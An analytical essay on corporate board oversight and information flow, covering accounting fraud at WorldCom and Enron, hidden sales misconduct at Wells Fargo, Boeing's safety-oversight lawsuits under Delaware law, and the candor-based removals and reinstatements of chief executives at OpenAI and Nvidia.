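In 1999 and 2000 Sullivan and his staff lowered WorldCom's reported costs mainly by releasing *accruals*, which here means money set aside in the accounts for bills that had not yet arrived. A company that has set aside too much can properly release the excess, but WorldCom released about $3.3 billion improperly, some of it without checking whether there was any excess.

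When the large accruals ran out, they began to record line costs as assets. Suppose a company pays $100 million this year to use other companies' lines. Recording the payment as an expense lowers this year's profit by $100 million. If the company pretends it bought equipment that will last ten years, it can spread the cost over those years and deduct only $10 million this year. It then reports $90 million more profit, although it has spent the same cash and owns nothing new. WorldCom moved $3.852 billion of line costs in this way during 2001 and the first quarter of 2002.

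The accounting department could make entries of hundreds of millions of dollars based only on an email or a spoken instruction. Employees in several finance groups knew or suspected that the entries were wrong. Some complained to their supervisors and a few refused to take part, but most believed they would lose their jobs if they objected forcefully.

In the spring of 2002 the internal auditors reviewed capital expenditures, the category of long-term investment in which WorldCom had recorded the line costs. They reported partly to Sullivan, and both he and the controller, David Myers, discouraged the review. The auditors persisted until Myers admitted that he could not justify the entries. Once the Audit Committee knew, it took the matter seriously and gave Sullivan a chance to defend the accounting. WorldCom's new external auditor, which had replaced Andersen, agreed that the entries were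 improper. The board fired Sullivan at once and obtained Myers's resignation.

| Date | Information | Who had it | When it reached the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | Improper release of $3.3 billion in accruals | Sullivan, Myers and some accounting staff | After the first announcement of the fraud in June 2002 |
| 2001–March 2002 | $3.852 billion of line costs recorded as assets | Sullivan, Myers and some accounting staff; Sullivan later said that Ebbers knew | June 2002 |
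| Before April 2002 | Ebbers's personal debts and the company's loans to him | Ebbers and the Compensation Committee | Before the fraud came to light; the board authorized the loans |
| Spring 2002 | Myers could not support the entries | Internal auditors | June 2002, through the Audit Committee |

Beresford and colleagues concluded that WorldCom's directors did not know about the fraud and had received nothing that should have alerted them, but criticized the board for relying so heavily on Ebbers and Sullivan that it had little chance of discovering the fraud. Because Sullivan's entries kept line costs close to their target, even a director who studied every page of the accounts could have concluded that the company was performing as promised.

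### Ebbers left before anyone exposed the fraud

WorldCom's board sought and obtained Ebbers's resignation in April 2002, about two months before it learned about the false entries. Beresford and colleagues discuss this decision as part of the history of the company's loans to Ebbers. He had borrowed against his WorldCom shares, and when the share price fell, his lenders demanded more money. The board authorized hundreds of millions of dollars in loans so that he could pay them without selling the shares.

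WorldCom's board could therefore act against a dominant chief executive when it had a reason it understood. It knew about the loans to Ebbers because it had authorized them. It could not see the accounts as clearly, so it removed him without knowing the most important reason to do so, a fraud that had begun in 1999. In 2005 a jury convicted Ebbers of securities fraud and other crimes.

Luck of this kind offers some protection, because a chief executive who behaves badly in one respect may be more likely to do so in others. A board that acts on visible faults will therefore sometimes remove someone whose worst conduct is still hidden. Ebbers's departure may also have helped the internal auditors, since Dyck and colleagues found that companies that reveal their own frauds usually do so around a change of management or a financial crisis. But Sullivan, who directed the false entries, was still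 at the company and tried to stop the review. Replacing the external auditor may have mattered as much as replacing the chief executive.

Ebbers's departure came too late for WorldCom's shareholders. The company filed for bankruptcy about three months afterward and later wrote off about $80 billion of the stated value of its assets.

### Information withheld and information not questioned

Enron's executives and advisers withheld the Raptors' shortfalls, the full Watkins letter and Andersen's private doubts from the board. The directors did not know these existed, so they had no obvious way to ask for them. In such cases, even a determined board could make little use of its right to dismiss the chief executive.

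Enron's directors could have obtained some of the other missing facts with a single request. A document written to attract investors to LJM2 advertised its managers' access to information inside Enron. It also named two more Enron finance officers as participants, though neither had permission to take part. One director received a copy in the mail and threw it away unread. LJM2's report to its investors in October 2000 showed how profitable its deals with Enron were, but no director asked to see it.

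The board's papers or discussions covered Fastow's conflict of interest, the high-risk accounting and the purpose of the first Raptor, so the directors needed no new source of information to act on them. They could have refused the deals, hired their own accountants, or told Fastow he would lose his job unless he disclosed his earnings.

WorldCom's directors had far less to question than Enron's, because false entries had already changed the figures they saw. They needed someone to test the underlying records and report to them without going through Sullivan, as the internal auditors eventually did. But a direct channel is not enough by itself. Enron's Audit Committee regularly met Andersen without management present and still missed the fraud.

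## How did the boards of Wells Fargo and Boeing come to be misinformed about known problems?

Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, was removing about a thousand employees a year over abusive sales practices. It kept records of the cases, so the problem was less secret than the fraud WorldCom's executives hid, but for years its directors didn't know the total. At the aircraft maker Boeing, employees raised concerns about the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed. Shareholders alleged that the board had no regular way of hearing those concerns.

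### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's branches belonged to a division called the Community Bank, which Carrie Tolstedt ran from 2007 to 2016. Its managers set yearly sales targets for products such as checking accounts and credit cards. They called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), the independent directors' account of the scandal, describes daily sales rankings and a January campaign with higher targets.

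Wells Fargo employees who missed their sales targets risked losing their jobs. Some met their targets by opening accounts that customers had not authorized, and regulators later put the number of suspect accounts at about two million. Others moved a customer's money into a new account to make the account look used, or changed the phone number on file so that the bank's quality-control callers couldn't reach the customer.

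The bank's own statistics showed the quality of sales falling. In 2005 customers put more than a trivial sum into about 90% of new checking and savings accounts. By 2012 the share was below 80%, and in Florida it was about 71%. Regional managers complained that the targets were unrealistic. Tolstedt and her senior colleagues blamed individual wrongdoers, and the bank fired those employees without asking why so many people were breaking the same rules.

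Several departments outside the Community Bank could have worked out what was happening there, but Wells Fargo let each division run itself. The bank's chief risk officer relied for information on the Community Bank's risk officer, who answered to Tolstedt. The human resources department had the records but no means of combining them. Company lawyers dealt with one case at a time. Internal auditors tested whether procedures worked, mostly concluded that they did, and left the division to examine the causes of misconduct.

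The audit committee of Wells Fargo's board had received papers mentioning sales misconduct since at least 2002. These were quarterly reports, some of them 50 to 150 pages long, that also covered embezzlement and expense fraud. The board also received a quarterly list of the bank's main risks, which typically had 20 to 40 entries but did not include sales misconduct until 2014.

Outsiders prompted the board to pay attention. After the *Los Angeles Times* described the abuses in December 2013, management began rating sales practices as a high risk. It lowered the rating to medium in February 2015, then raised it again that May, when the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank.

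### How a number disappeared from the board papers

Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the board's Risk Committee, asked for a presentation on the lawsuit and the bank's sales practices. John Stumpf, the bank's chief executive and chair, read a draft and told the staff to add the number of employees the bank had dismissed. The next version stated that the regional bank had dismissed about 1% of its employees for sales misconduct in 2013 and 2014.

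That figure was removed during a call between the division's managers and company lawyers. None of the participants who later gave interviews remembered why. After reading the emails, Wells Fargo's independent directors concluded that the division's risk officer, with Tolstedt's support, had most likely argued that the figure was unreliable. The head of internal investigations had defended it.

On May 19, 2015, the committee heard that Wells Fargo had dismissed 230 people after an investigation in 2013 and 2014. That investigation covered only false phone numbers and sham deposits, and it treated employees as suspects for false phone numbers only after they had made 50 changes in three months. Across the whole division, internal investigators had recorded 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. The total, 2,522, was about 11 times the number the directors heard.

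In 2023 Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. She admitted that a memo from May 2015 had left out how many employees the bank had dismissed or allowed to resign over sales misconduct.

The true scale reached the directors in stages:

| Date | Who received the figure | Departures over sales misconduct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Risk Committee | 230, from one investigation | Community Bank managers |
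| May 2016 | Audit committee | 1,327 in 2014 and 960 in 2015 | The bank's chief ethics officer |
| July 2016 | Audit committee | 483 in the first five months of 2016 | Management |
| September 2016 | Whole board | About 5,300 from January 2011 to March 2016 | The bank's settlement with regulators |

Several directors said they felt misled, with good reason. But the 5,300 departures averaged about 1,000 a year, and the audit committee had seen figures of that size four months earlier. The Risk Committee also knew it had not received everything it had asked for. Its members found Tolstedt's April 2015 presentation superficial and harshly criticized the one in May, and in October Hernandez thought she was playing down the problem again. Even so, the total did not arrive until a year after they asked for it.

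The directors who wrote this account were partly judging themselves. They admitted that they should have centralized risk management sooner, insisted on detailed plans, and pushed harder for Tolstedt's removal. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that they had largely ignored their own central role, and *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself*, a commentary in Canadian HR Reporter, made a similar complaint. However, emails from the time record the dispute over the missing 1% figure, so that part of the account doesn't depend on the directors' word.

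### Why Stumpf left

At Wells Fargo, a division head held the private information, not the chief executive, who usually holds it in economists' models. The directors faulted Stumpf, the chief executive, for trusting her and being too slow to investigate. He had championed the sales strategy for years and believed that a few bad employees were causing the trouble.

By late 2015 many directors thought Tolstedt was the wrong person for the job, though they still believed that the bank had dismissed only about 230 people. In December, Hernandez and the lead independent director told Stumpf that she could no longer lead the division. Stumpf still supported her. Tim Sloan, who had just become her supervisor, asked for six months to assess her, and most directors thought that was reasonable. In February 2016, Stumpf urged the board's pay committee to treat her like the other senior executives. Some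 members objected but gave in when he persisted. Tolstedt stopped running the division at the end of July, and the bank announced that she would retire.

The board therefore had a reason and the power to act, but it waited for the chief executive to agree. Better figures might have sped up the decision, but missing information doesn't explain the whole delay.

On September 8, 2016, the bank agreed to pay $185 million to regulators and the city. Public anger followed, and Stumpf faced hostile questions in both houses of Congress. On September 25 he agreed to give up about $41 million in stock awards, and on October 12 he resigned. The board never formally dismissed him, but it later took back another $28 million of his pay.

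Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reported that Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, opposed re-electing 12 of the 15 directors. Shareholders re-elected all of them in April 2017, some only narrowly.

### Boeing before the first crash

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with software that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On October 29, 2018, a faulty reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crash with the same cause killed another 157.

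Boeing's shareholders sued the directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specializes in company law. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the main claim against the directors to proceed. At that stage a judge must accept the shareholders' factual allegations and draw reasonable inferences in their favor. The shareholders had obtained many internal documents, but their account was never tested at trial.

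They alleged that none of the board's committees was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk but concentrated on financial risk. The full board did not regularly set aside time for safety, and no rule required management to report on it. Managers raised the subject when they chose to, and mostly passed on favorable information or discussed business strategy. Employees' safety complaints went to management but did not reach the board.

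Wells Fargo's directors had asked for a specific figure, so they could notice that they hadn't received it. According to the shareholders, Boeing's directors had never decided what information they should receive, so they could not tell whether a lack of reports meant a lack of problems.

According to the complaint, the directors first discussed the first crash as a group on November 23, almost four weeks after it happened, on an optional call. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive and chair, assured them that the plane was safe, and much of the discussion concerned bad publicity. In February 2019 they decided to postpone their own investigation while regulators were still working on theirs. The second crash came the next month. The court also referred to allegations that the board had overemphasized rapid production, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

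The Boeing directors disputed this account. In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, they objected that the judge had seen only part of the record. They wanted her to read complete transcripts from David Calhoun, a senior director who had told journalists that the board responded quickly. The parties settled in November 2021, before the directors had to prove their version, and the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million.

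Muilenburg kept his job for nine months after the second crash. The board made Calhoun chair in October 2019 and removed Muilenburg as chief executive that December. Boeing said the change was needed to restore confidence among regulators and customers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had just criticized the company's timetable for returning the MAX to service, and Boeing had announced a halt in production. Muilenburg left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits but no severance, and Calhoun replaced him as chief executive.

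By the time each chief executive left, newspapers had widely reported the reasons for removing him. Neither board needed private information to make that decision, though better information might have led it to act earlier.

### What directors have to set up

Delaware's *duty of oversight* comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million after employees broke laws against paying doctors for referrals. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing them important information. He also wrote that a claim that directors had failed in this duty was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

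In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach their duty of oversight if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Either way, they must have known that they were not doing their job, so gross negligence isn't enough. The distinction matters because most large companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but the law doesn't let a charter excuse bad faith.

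For years afterwards, few of these claims survived a motion to dismiss. That began to change with the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019) describes how a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell's products killed three people and nearly bankrupted the company. Managers had received alarming test results, but according to the minutes, the board heard only favorable information about food safety. The company argued that it had followed food-safety regulations and that managers had discussed operations with the directors. The court replied that a company that makes only ice cream needs a system for keeping its board informed about food safety, and allowed the case to go ahead.

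*Marchand* made it harder for directors to defend having no system for monitoring a risk central to the business. The Boeing ruling applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety, and *Boeing* (2021), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, places it in a series of such decisions after product-safety disasters. A federal judge in California also let an oversight claim against Wells Fargo's directors proceed, and their insurers paid $240 million to settle it.

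Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle, because the claim belongs to the company and its directors normally decide whether to sue. To take over that decision, shareholders must give specific facts showing that at least half the board cannot consider the matter impartially, for example because those directors are likely to be liable. They usually have to do this before they can question anyone under oath. Most of their evidence comes from company records that Delaware law lets them inspect, and in 2025 the state narrowed that right mainly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers.

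### Boeing's second case

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet, causing only minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts from the plug during a repair and had neither put them back nor recorded the removal. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn, who had since joined the Delaware Supreme Court, returned to hear the case.

In August 2026, Zurn (2026) dismissed every claim in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, the opposite of the 2021 result. This time the board had discussed aircraft safety at each meeting. Its Aerospace Safety Committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and managers were supposed to tell directors about serious incidents within 24 hours where practicable.

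The shareholders filled 95 pages with warnings from the board's own papers. Zurn accepted that the directors had received them but found no sign of bad faith in their response. Under Delaware law, a *red flag* must clearly show that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and must concern the kind of problem that later caused the harm. Reports of inexperienced workers and of repairs to faulty parts described ordinary business risks. Reports of loose debris and poor control of tools had no demonstrated connection with the missing bolts.

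Two other warnings were closer to the cause. The board knew that employees sometimes certified work as complete when it was not, and according to a 2023 report, efforts to fix this had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn noted that management was still working on the problem and had not asked the board to step in. The directors also knew that the FAA had sent Boeing formal notices about its regulatory compliance. The shareholders argued that some of these notices concerned records of removed parts, but could not show that the directors knew this.

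Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose law firm represented Boeing's directors, stress how much the ruling defers to boards. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) draws a similar lesson and notes that the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety.

### Does the threat of liability improve reporting?

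Boeing's directors received more safety information after the crashes than before them, and they reacted faster. In 2018 they took almost four weeks to discuss a crash that killed 189 people. In 2024 the safety committee met within a day of an accident in which nobody died.

It is harder to credit the lawsuit with Boeing's changes. The settlement required a safety committee, but the board had already created one in August 2019, before the shareholders sued. The threat of liability may have contributed to that decision, since *Marchand* had come out two months earlier, but so may the deaths of 346 people and the grounding of the plane. In 2021 Boeing promised prosecutors that it would strengthen its compliance program, and some of the later reporting to the board concerned that agreement.

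Directors don't always learn more from receiving more reports. *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) presents lawyers' advice that directors document their safety oversight in a form the company could give to shareholders who request records. Good minutes can help a board keep track of unanswered questions. But a company can follow this advice by adding a safety item to every agenda without making the figures its board receives more accurate.

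Insurance also weakens the threat of personal liability. Insurers paid in both the Boeing and the Wells Fargo settlements, so directors mainly risked embarrassment and years of litigation. Those risks may still strongly motivate directors who care about their reputations. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* (2019) describes the possibility of personal liability as a powerful message to boards.

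### Too weak, or too quick to judge by hindsight?

Critics who find the doctrine too weak can point out that it doesn't require reports to the board to be true or complete. Courts ask whether a reporting system exists and whether directors consciously ignored its reports. Wells Fargo had committees, risk ratings, auditors and outside consultants, but its directors were still given a figure of 230 instead of 2,522.

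The rule can make directors legally safer if they don't know about a problem. If Boeing's directors had asked what the FAA's notices were about, learned that workers were failing to record the removal of parts, and then done nothing, shareholders would have had a stronger case against them. After *Marchand*, directors take a serious risk if they set up no reporting system, but once they have one, they gain some legal protection by not asking too much about vague entries in it.

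The directors did not withhold the information themselves. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery partly addressed this by holding that officers also owe a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warnings upward. Shareholders still have to prove bad faith, and their claims against 13 officers in the second Boeing case failed.

The opposite worry is that any disaster makes earlier warnings look obvious. Suppose a board hears 200 warnings of similar seriousness over three years, and one of them precedes a fatal accident. Before the accident, a director had no reason to give that warning more than a one-in-200 chance of being the important one. But a lawyer can later put it on the first page of a complaint, and judges and juries who know about the accident may find it hard to imagine the director's uncertainty.

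Judging directors this way could make reporting worse. If warnings in board papers become evidence against the directors who read them, managers and lawyers have a reason to soften or omit them. They might instead send the board everything, so that urgent items get lost among routine ones. Zurn raised a version of this concern when she declined to treat Boeing's extensive reporting as evidence of disloyalty. Directors might also reject worthwhile risks or refuse to join the boards of companies with dangerous products, where good oversight matters most.

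Hindsight is a strong objection to holding directors liable whenever a known risk leads to disaster. The objection is much weaker against requiring a reporting system, because a court can check whether a board had one, and whether directors ever compared management's reports with another source, without considering how things turned out. Delaware law does not generally require such a comparison, since directors may rely in good faith on what officers tell them. At Wells Fargo, the comparison might have taken one phone call, because the head of internal investigations had the figures for both years before the Risk Committee met.

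## What happens when a board removes a chief executive for a lack of candor?

Wells Fargo and Boeing parted with their chief executives after public scandals, but directors at two companies in the AI industry cited a lack of candor. The board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been candid with it. He returned five days later. In November 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia accepted the resignation of its founder, Jensen Huang, and its chair told staff that a "lack of candor" was part of the reason. The same directors reinstated him after 11 days.

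A lack of candor affects what the board knows, whatever the company's results. By the earlier option calculation, a board whose information explains a quarter of the variance in ability would gain about 0.156σ over a single period by switching to an equally able but completely open chief executive. That is less than a third of the 0.5σ it would lose through the dismissal. Better information might make up for that loss over several years. But a board has a much stronger reason to act if it suspects that the chief executive is hiding something harmful.

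### What OpenAI's directors said Altman kept from them

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board controlled the business that sold its products. Investors held stakes in the business but could not vote the directors out. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in 2018, later testified that she believed OpenAI had been set up to resist pressure from investors. The board still relied on OpenAI's executives to keep it informed.

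On November 17, 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman: McCauley, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, held the other two seats. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no examples.

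In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that the directors had learned from Twitter of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name for convenience and that he had no financial interest in it.

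Shivon Zilis, another former director, supported part of this account at a trial in 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without any communication with directors. Zilis works for a company owned by Elon Musk, who brought the lawsuit. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, so its managers may not have thought the launch important enough to tell the board.

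Each of these omissions might have an innocent explanation, and Toner did not claim that any one was decisive. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) describes her testimony that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

Outside directors would have struggled to see such a pattern from board papers. Toner testified that the decision began partly with Sutskever, who confided his concerns to her. He then wrote the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever had been thinking about these concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). In a 2025 deposition, he said most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief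 technology officer.

Unlike Enron's directors, OpenAI's had senior insiders who were willing to report on an executive directly to the board. But both informants worked under Altman. The directors could not easily check the informants' accounts with other staff without alerting him, and they did not ask him to respond before they voted.

### How staff and investors reversed the decision

The directors had warned almost nobody. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, found out shortly before the public did. Employees got the same brief explanation as everyone else. McCauley testified that the directors then heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and describing an "evil coup".

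The board made Murati interim chief executive. She had supplied some of the evidence against Altman, but she testified that she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared that OpenAI would fall apart.

Investors had no legal power over the board, but Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and then to any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

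Sutskever signed the letter too. He testified that he changed his position to keep the company from being destroyed, which is different from deciding his memo was wrong.

The directors could have refused to resign, but they might soon have controlled a company with few employees. They agreed to Altman's return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new members joined. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors had less safety experience than those they replaced.

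A more detailed explanation might have persuaded some of the staff, but it might also have revealed who had supplied the evidence, at a time when the board needed Murati to run the company. Directors who rely on confidential informants can have enough evidence to dismiss a chief executive but be unable to share it.

### What the law firm's review concluded

As part of the agreement, Altman accepted an investigation. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings but not a full report.

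WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. It found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. It concluded that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that his conduct did not require his removal.

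These conclusions largely leave open whether Altman was candid with the board. Nobody had argued that the law obliged the board to dismiss him, so both sides could accept that his conduct did not require it. The published summary did not say which of Altman's statements in the directors' examples were accurate. The new board decided how much to publish while Altman was its chief executive.

### The sworn accounts of May 2026

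Musk, who had helped fund OpenAI in its early years, sued it for abandoning its charitable mission and asked the court to remove Altman. His lawyers made Altman's honesty a central theme of the trial, so the former directors had to explain under oath why they had fired Altman.

McCauley listed "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. She said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them and had heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive with her and others.

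Altman disagreed and described himself on the stand as "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman said he believed so. He acknowledged that people he had done business with had called him deceptive.

Several witnesses made similar accusations against Altman, but their accounts were not fully independent. Toner and McCauley relied partly on Sutskever, who relied partly on Murati. Some of them also had reasons to criticize Altman. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats while he kept his job, and Murati and Sutskever had founded rival AI companies. Murati's account of his deceptions gains credibility because she also said she had wanted him to stay.

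Molo also contended that Altman had released a model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that no board should tolerate such conduct or a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. Schizer assumed that Molo's claims were true, so his opinion was not evidence for them.

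Musk's case was about OpenAI's charitable purpose and its change into a profit-making business. OpenAI won, but the verdict did not decide whether Altman had been candid with his directors in 2023.

### What Nvidia's directors asked and what they heard

Huang had led Nvidia for 33 years. He held a small minority of its shares, so he could not replace directors who dismissed him.

The case began with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US authorities are investigating over whether it diverted Nvidia's chips to China in breach of export restrictions. US officials also suspect one of its former executives of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies this, and Reuters has not been able to verify it. Huang had a personal relationship with that executive. If the board had known, it would have had a business reason to examine Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, whatever directors thought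 of his private life.

In October 2025 the *New York Times* drew attention to Huang's meetings with the executive. *Wired*, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the board questioned Huang about the relationship and that he spent a year denying anything improper, according to a summary in The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang* (2026).

Huang's sworn testimony conflicts with this. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he "did not volunteer" the matter to the board or the company. He said the directors had not asked him about it directly until recently.

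The evidence of what Huang told his managers is stronger. Reuters reported in *Ex-Nvidia CEO misled top lawyer on affair with Chinese businesswoman, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) that Huang had said in the autumn of 2025, and again in October 2026, that his dealings with the executive were appropriate. Tim Teter, the general counsel, was among those he told. Reuters had seen the October messages but relied on two unnamed people for the earlier conversations. According to *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026), Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, questioned Teter in private and said afterwards that he believed Teter had not known about the relationship. Mast also said that Teter's testimony contradicted Huang's.

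Both versions of what the board asked could be partly true if directors asked Teter, who then asked Huang and passed on his answers. The directors would then have heard Huang's account secondhand. If they asked nobody, they left managers who worked for Huang to handle a press report about a major customer. Either way, they seem to have had no independent check on his account for a year.

Press reports supplied one:

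| Date | What became public or known | Source | What the board did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Huang's meetings with the Megaspeed executive | *New York Times* | Reportedly questioned Huang, who disputes this |
| Late October 2026 | US suspicions about the executive | Press reports | Was reluctant to act or comment |
| November 6 | US officials described the relationship as romantic | *Financial Times*; Huang then admitted it to Teter | Announced an investigation on November 8 |
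| November 11 | A relationship with an Nvidia employee | *New York Times* | Met that night and obtained Huang's resignation |

The Straits Times' *Whatever. I don't care* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes how Teter went to Huang's house after the November 6 article and got the admission. Most directors still did not want to take a public position. Teter, who was also the board's secretary, told them they had to act. Without the article, he might have had no reason to doubt Huang's earlier answers, and the board might have waited longer if he had not pressed it.

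The board initially supported Huang, declaring its "confidence in Jensen and his leadership team" when it opened the investigation (Hanson, 2026, *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had Third Affair; Nvidia Exit Caps Week of Scandal*). In Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, an e-mail to staff that day, Huang apologized for personal misconduct and promised to cooperate, but did not mention a relationship with an employee. Two days later, Nvidia announced that its independent directors had hired Joon Kim, a former federal prosecutor, and the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz to investigate.

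Before the November 11 article, the directors could believe that Huang had concealed one thing and had now told them about it. The article gave them reason to think that he admitted only what journalists had already found. He resigned that night because, according to the Bloomberg report, the board gave him no choice.

### Why the board took Huang back

On November 17 the new chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. The next day Jones told employees that the board had accepted Huang's resignation because of Huang's personal conduct and lack of candor. On November 23 the directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang.

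Nvidia said the directors had held several discussions with Huang and were now "satisfied" with his candor. Input from senior levels of the US government had also made them confident that his return posed no national security risk. The investigation would continue to its conclusion.

Directors learn little about a person's candor by talking to that person. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a chief executive is still hiding something important. Over several meetings, an honest chief executive would convince them 95% of the time, and one with something to hide would convince them 85% of the time. If they are convinced, they should lower their estimate only to 47%. A clean report from an investigation that could find 70% of hidden problems and never raised a false alarm would lower it to 23%. Nvidia's board had commissioned such an investigation and acted before it was finished.

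The government's input is harder to assess. US officials may have known much more than the directors about the alleged intelligence operation, so the board had good reason to consult them about national security. But they could not tell the directors whether Huang had been honest with the board, and they wanted a particular outcome. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump said he believed his intervention was crucial. Huang testified that he received two calls from Trump while out of office, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to the board.

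In The Straits Times' *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test* (2026), Reuters says the board acted under pressure from Trump. Nvidia needs government permission for many of its exports, so its directors could hardly treat a request from the president as ordinary advice. Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, later said the decision was the board's responsibility. It may be hard to establish exactly what officials asked for. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*, reports that Huang could not recall whether he had deleted texts with Trump and the commerce secretary.

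Directors also had business reasons to want Huang back. He testified that Nvidia had no designated successor, which would have made him harder to replace. By mid-November, Nvidia's share price had fallen more than 30% from its October peak, and it rose briefly on the day he returned. A Justice Department official said in December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. None of this explains why the board could not have kept Colette Kress, the finance chief, as interim chief executive until the investigators reported.

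The directors' ties to Huang may help explain it. Four of the ten had joined the board in the 1990s, and the lead independent director had chaired Nvidia's longtime law firm. Even before he resigned, AsiaOne's *Nvidia's clubby board faces a sticky 'honey pot' test* (2026) raised doubts about whether the board could investigate him independently. Yet the same directors had forced him out, so friendship alone cannot explain both decisions.

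In the opinion article *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"*, Tian (2026) and two colleagues at Yale criticized the directors for reversing their decision before their investigators had finished. They noted that other companies, including Boeing and Hewlett-Packard, had removed chief executives over concealed or prohibited relationships and not taken them back.

The board did create new sources of information. It set up a committee of independent directors, with its own lawyers and advisers, to oversee export controls and national security. It also announced a new post of chief compliance officer, who would report to a board committee. But according to Reuters, Nvidia later changed this so that the officer would report partly to Huang.

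### The shareholder complaint

On December 4, Rob Jennis, the trustee of a trust that owns Nvidia shares, sued the directors and Huang in the Delaware Court of Chancery. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia investor sues board for damage caused by rehiring Huang*, Jennis alleges that the directors breached their duties by rehiring Huang, and that Huang breached his by concealing the relationship. Huang's spokesperson declined to comment, and Nvidia did not respond.

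Unlike the oversight claims at Boeing and Wells Fargo, the claim against the directors concerns a decision they made rather than a problem they missed. Delaware's business judgment rule normally protects a decision to hire someone. Jennis could try to show that most of the directors were too close to Huang to judge him impartially, or that they acted in bad faith. He could also argue that they decided without enough information, since their own investigation was unfinished. But that argument might not win him damages, because charters commonly protect directors from having to pay for carelessness.

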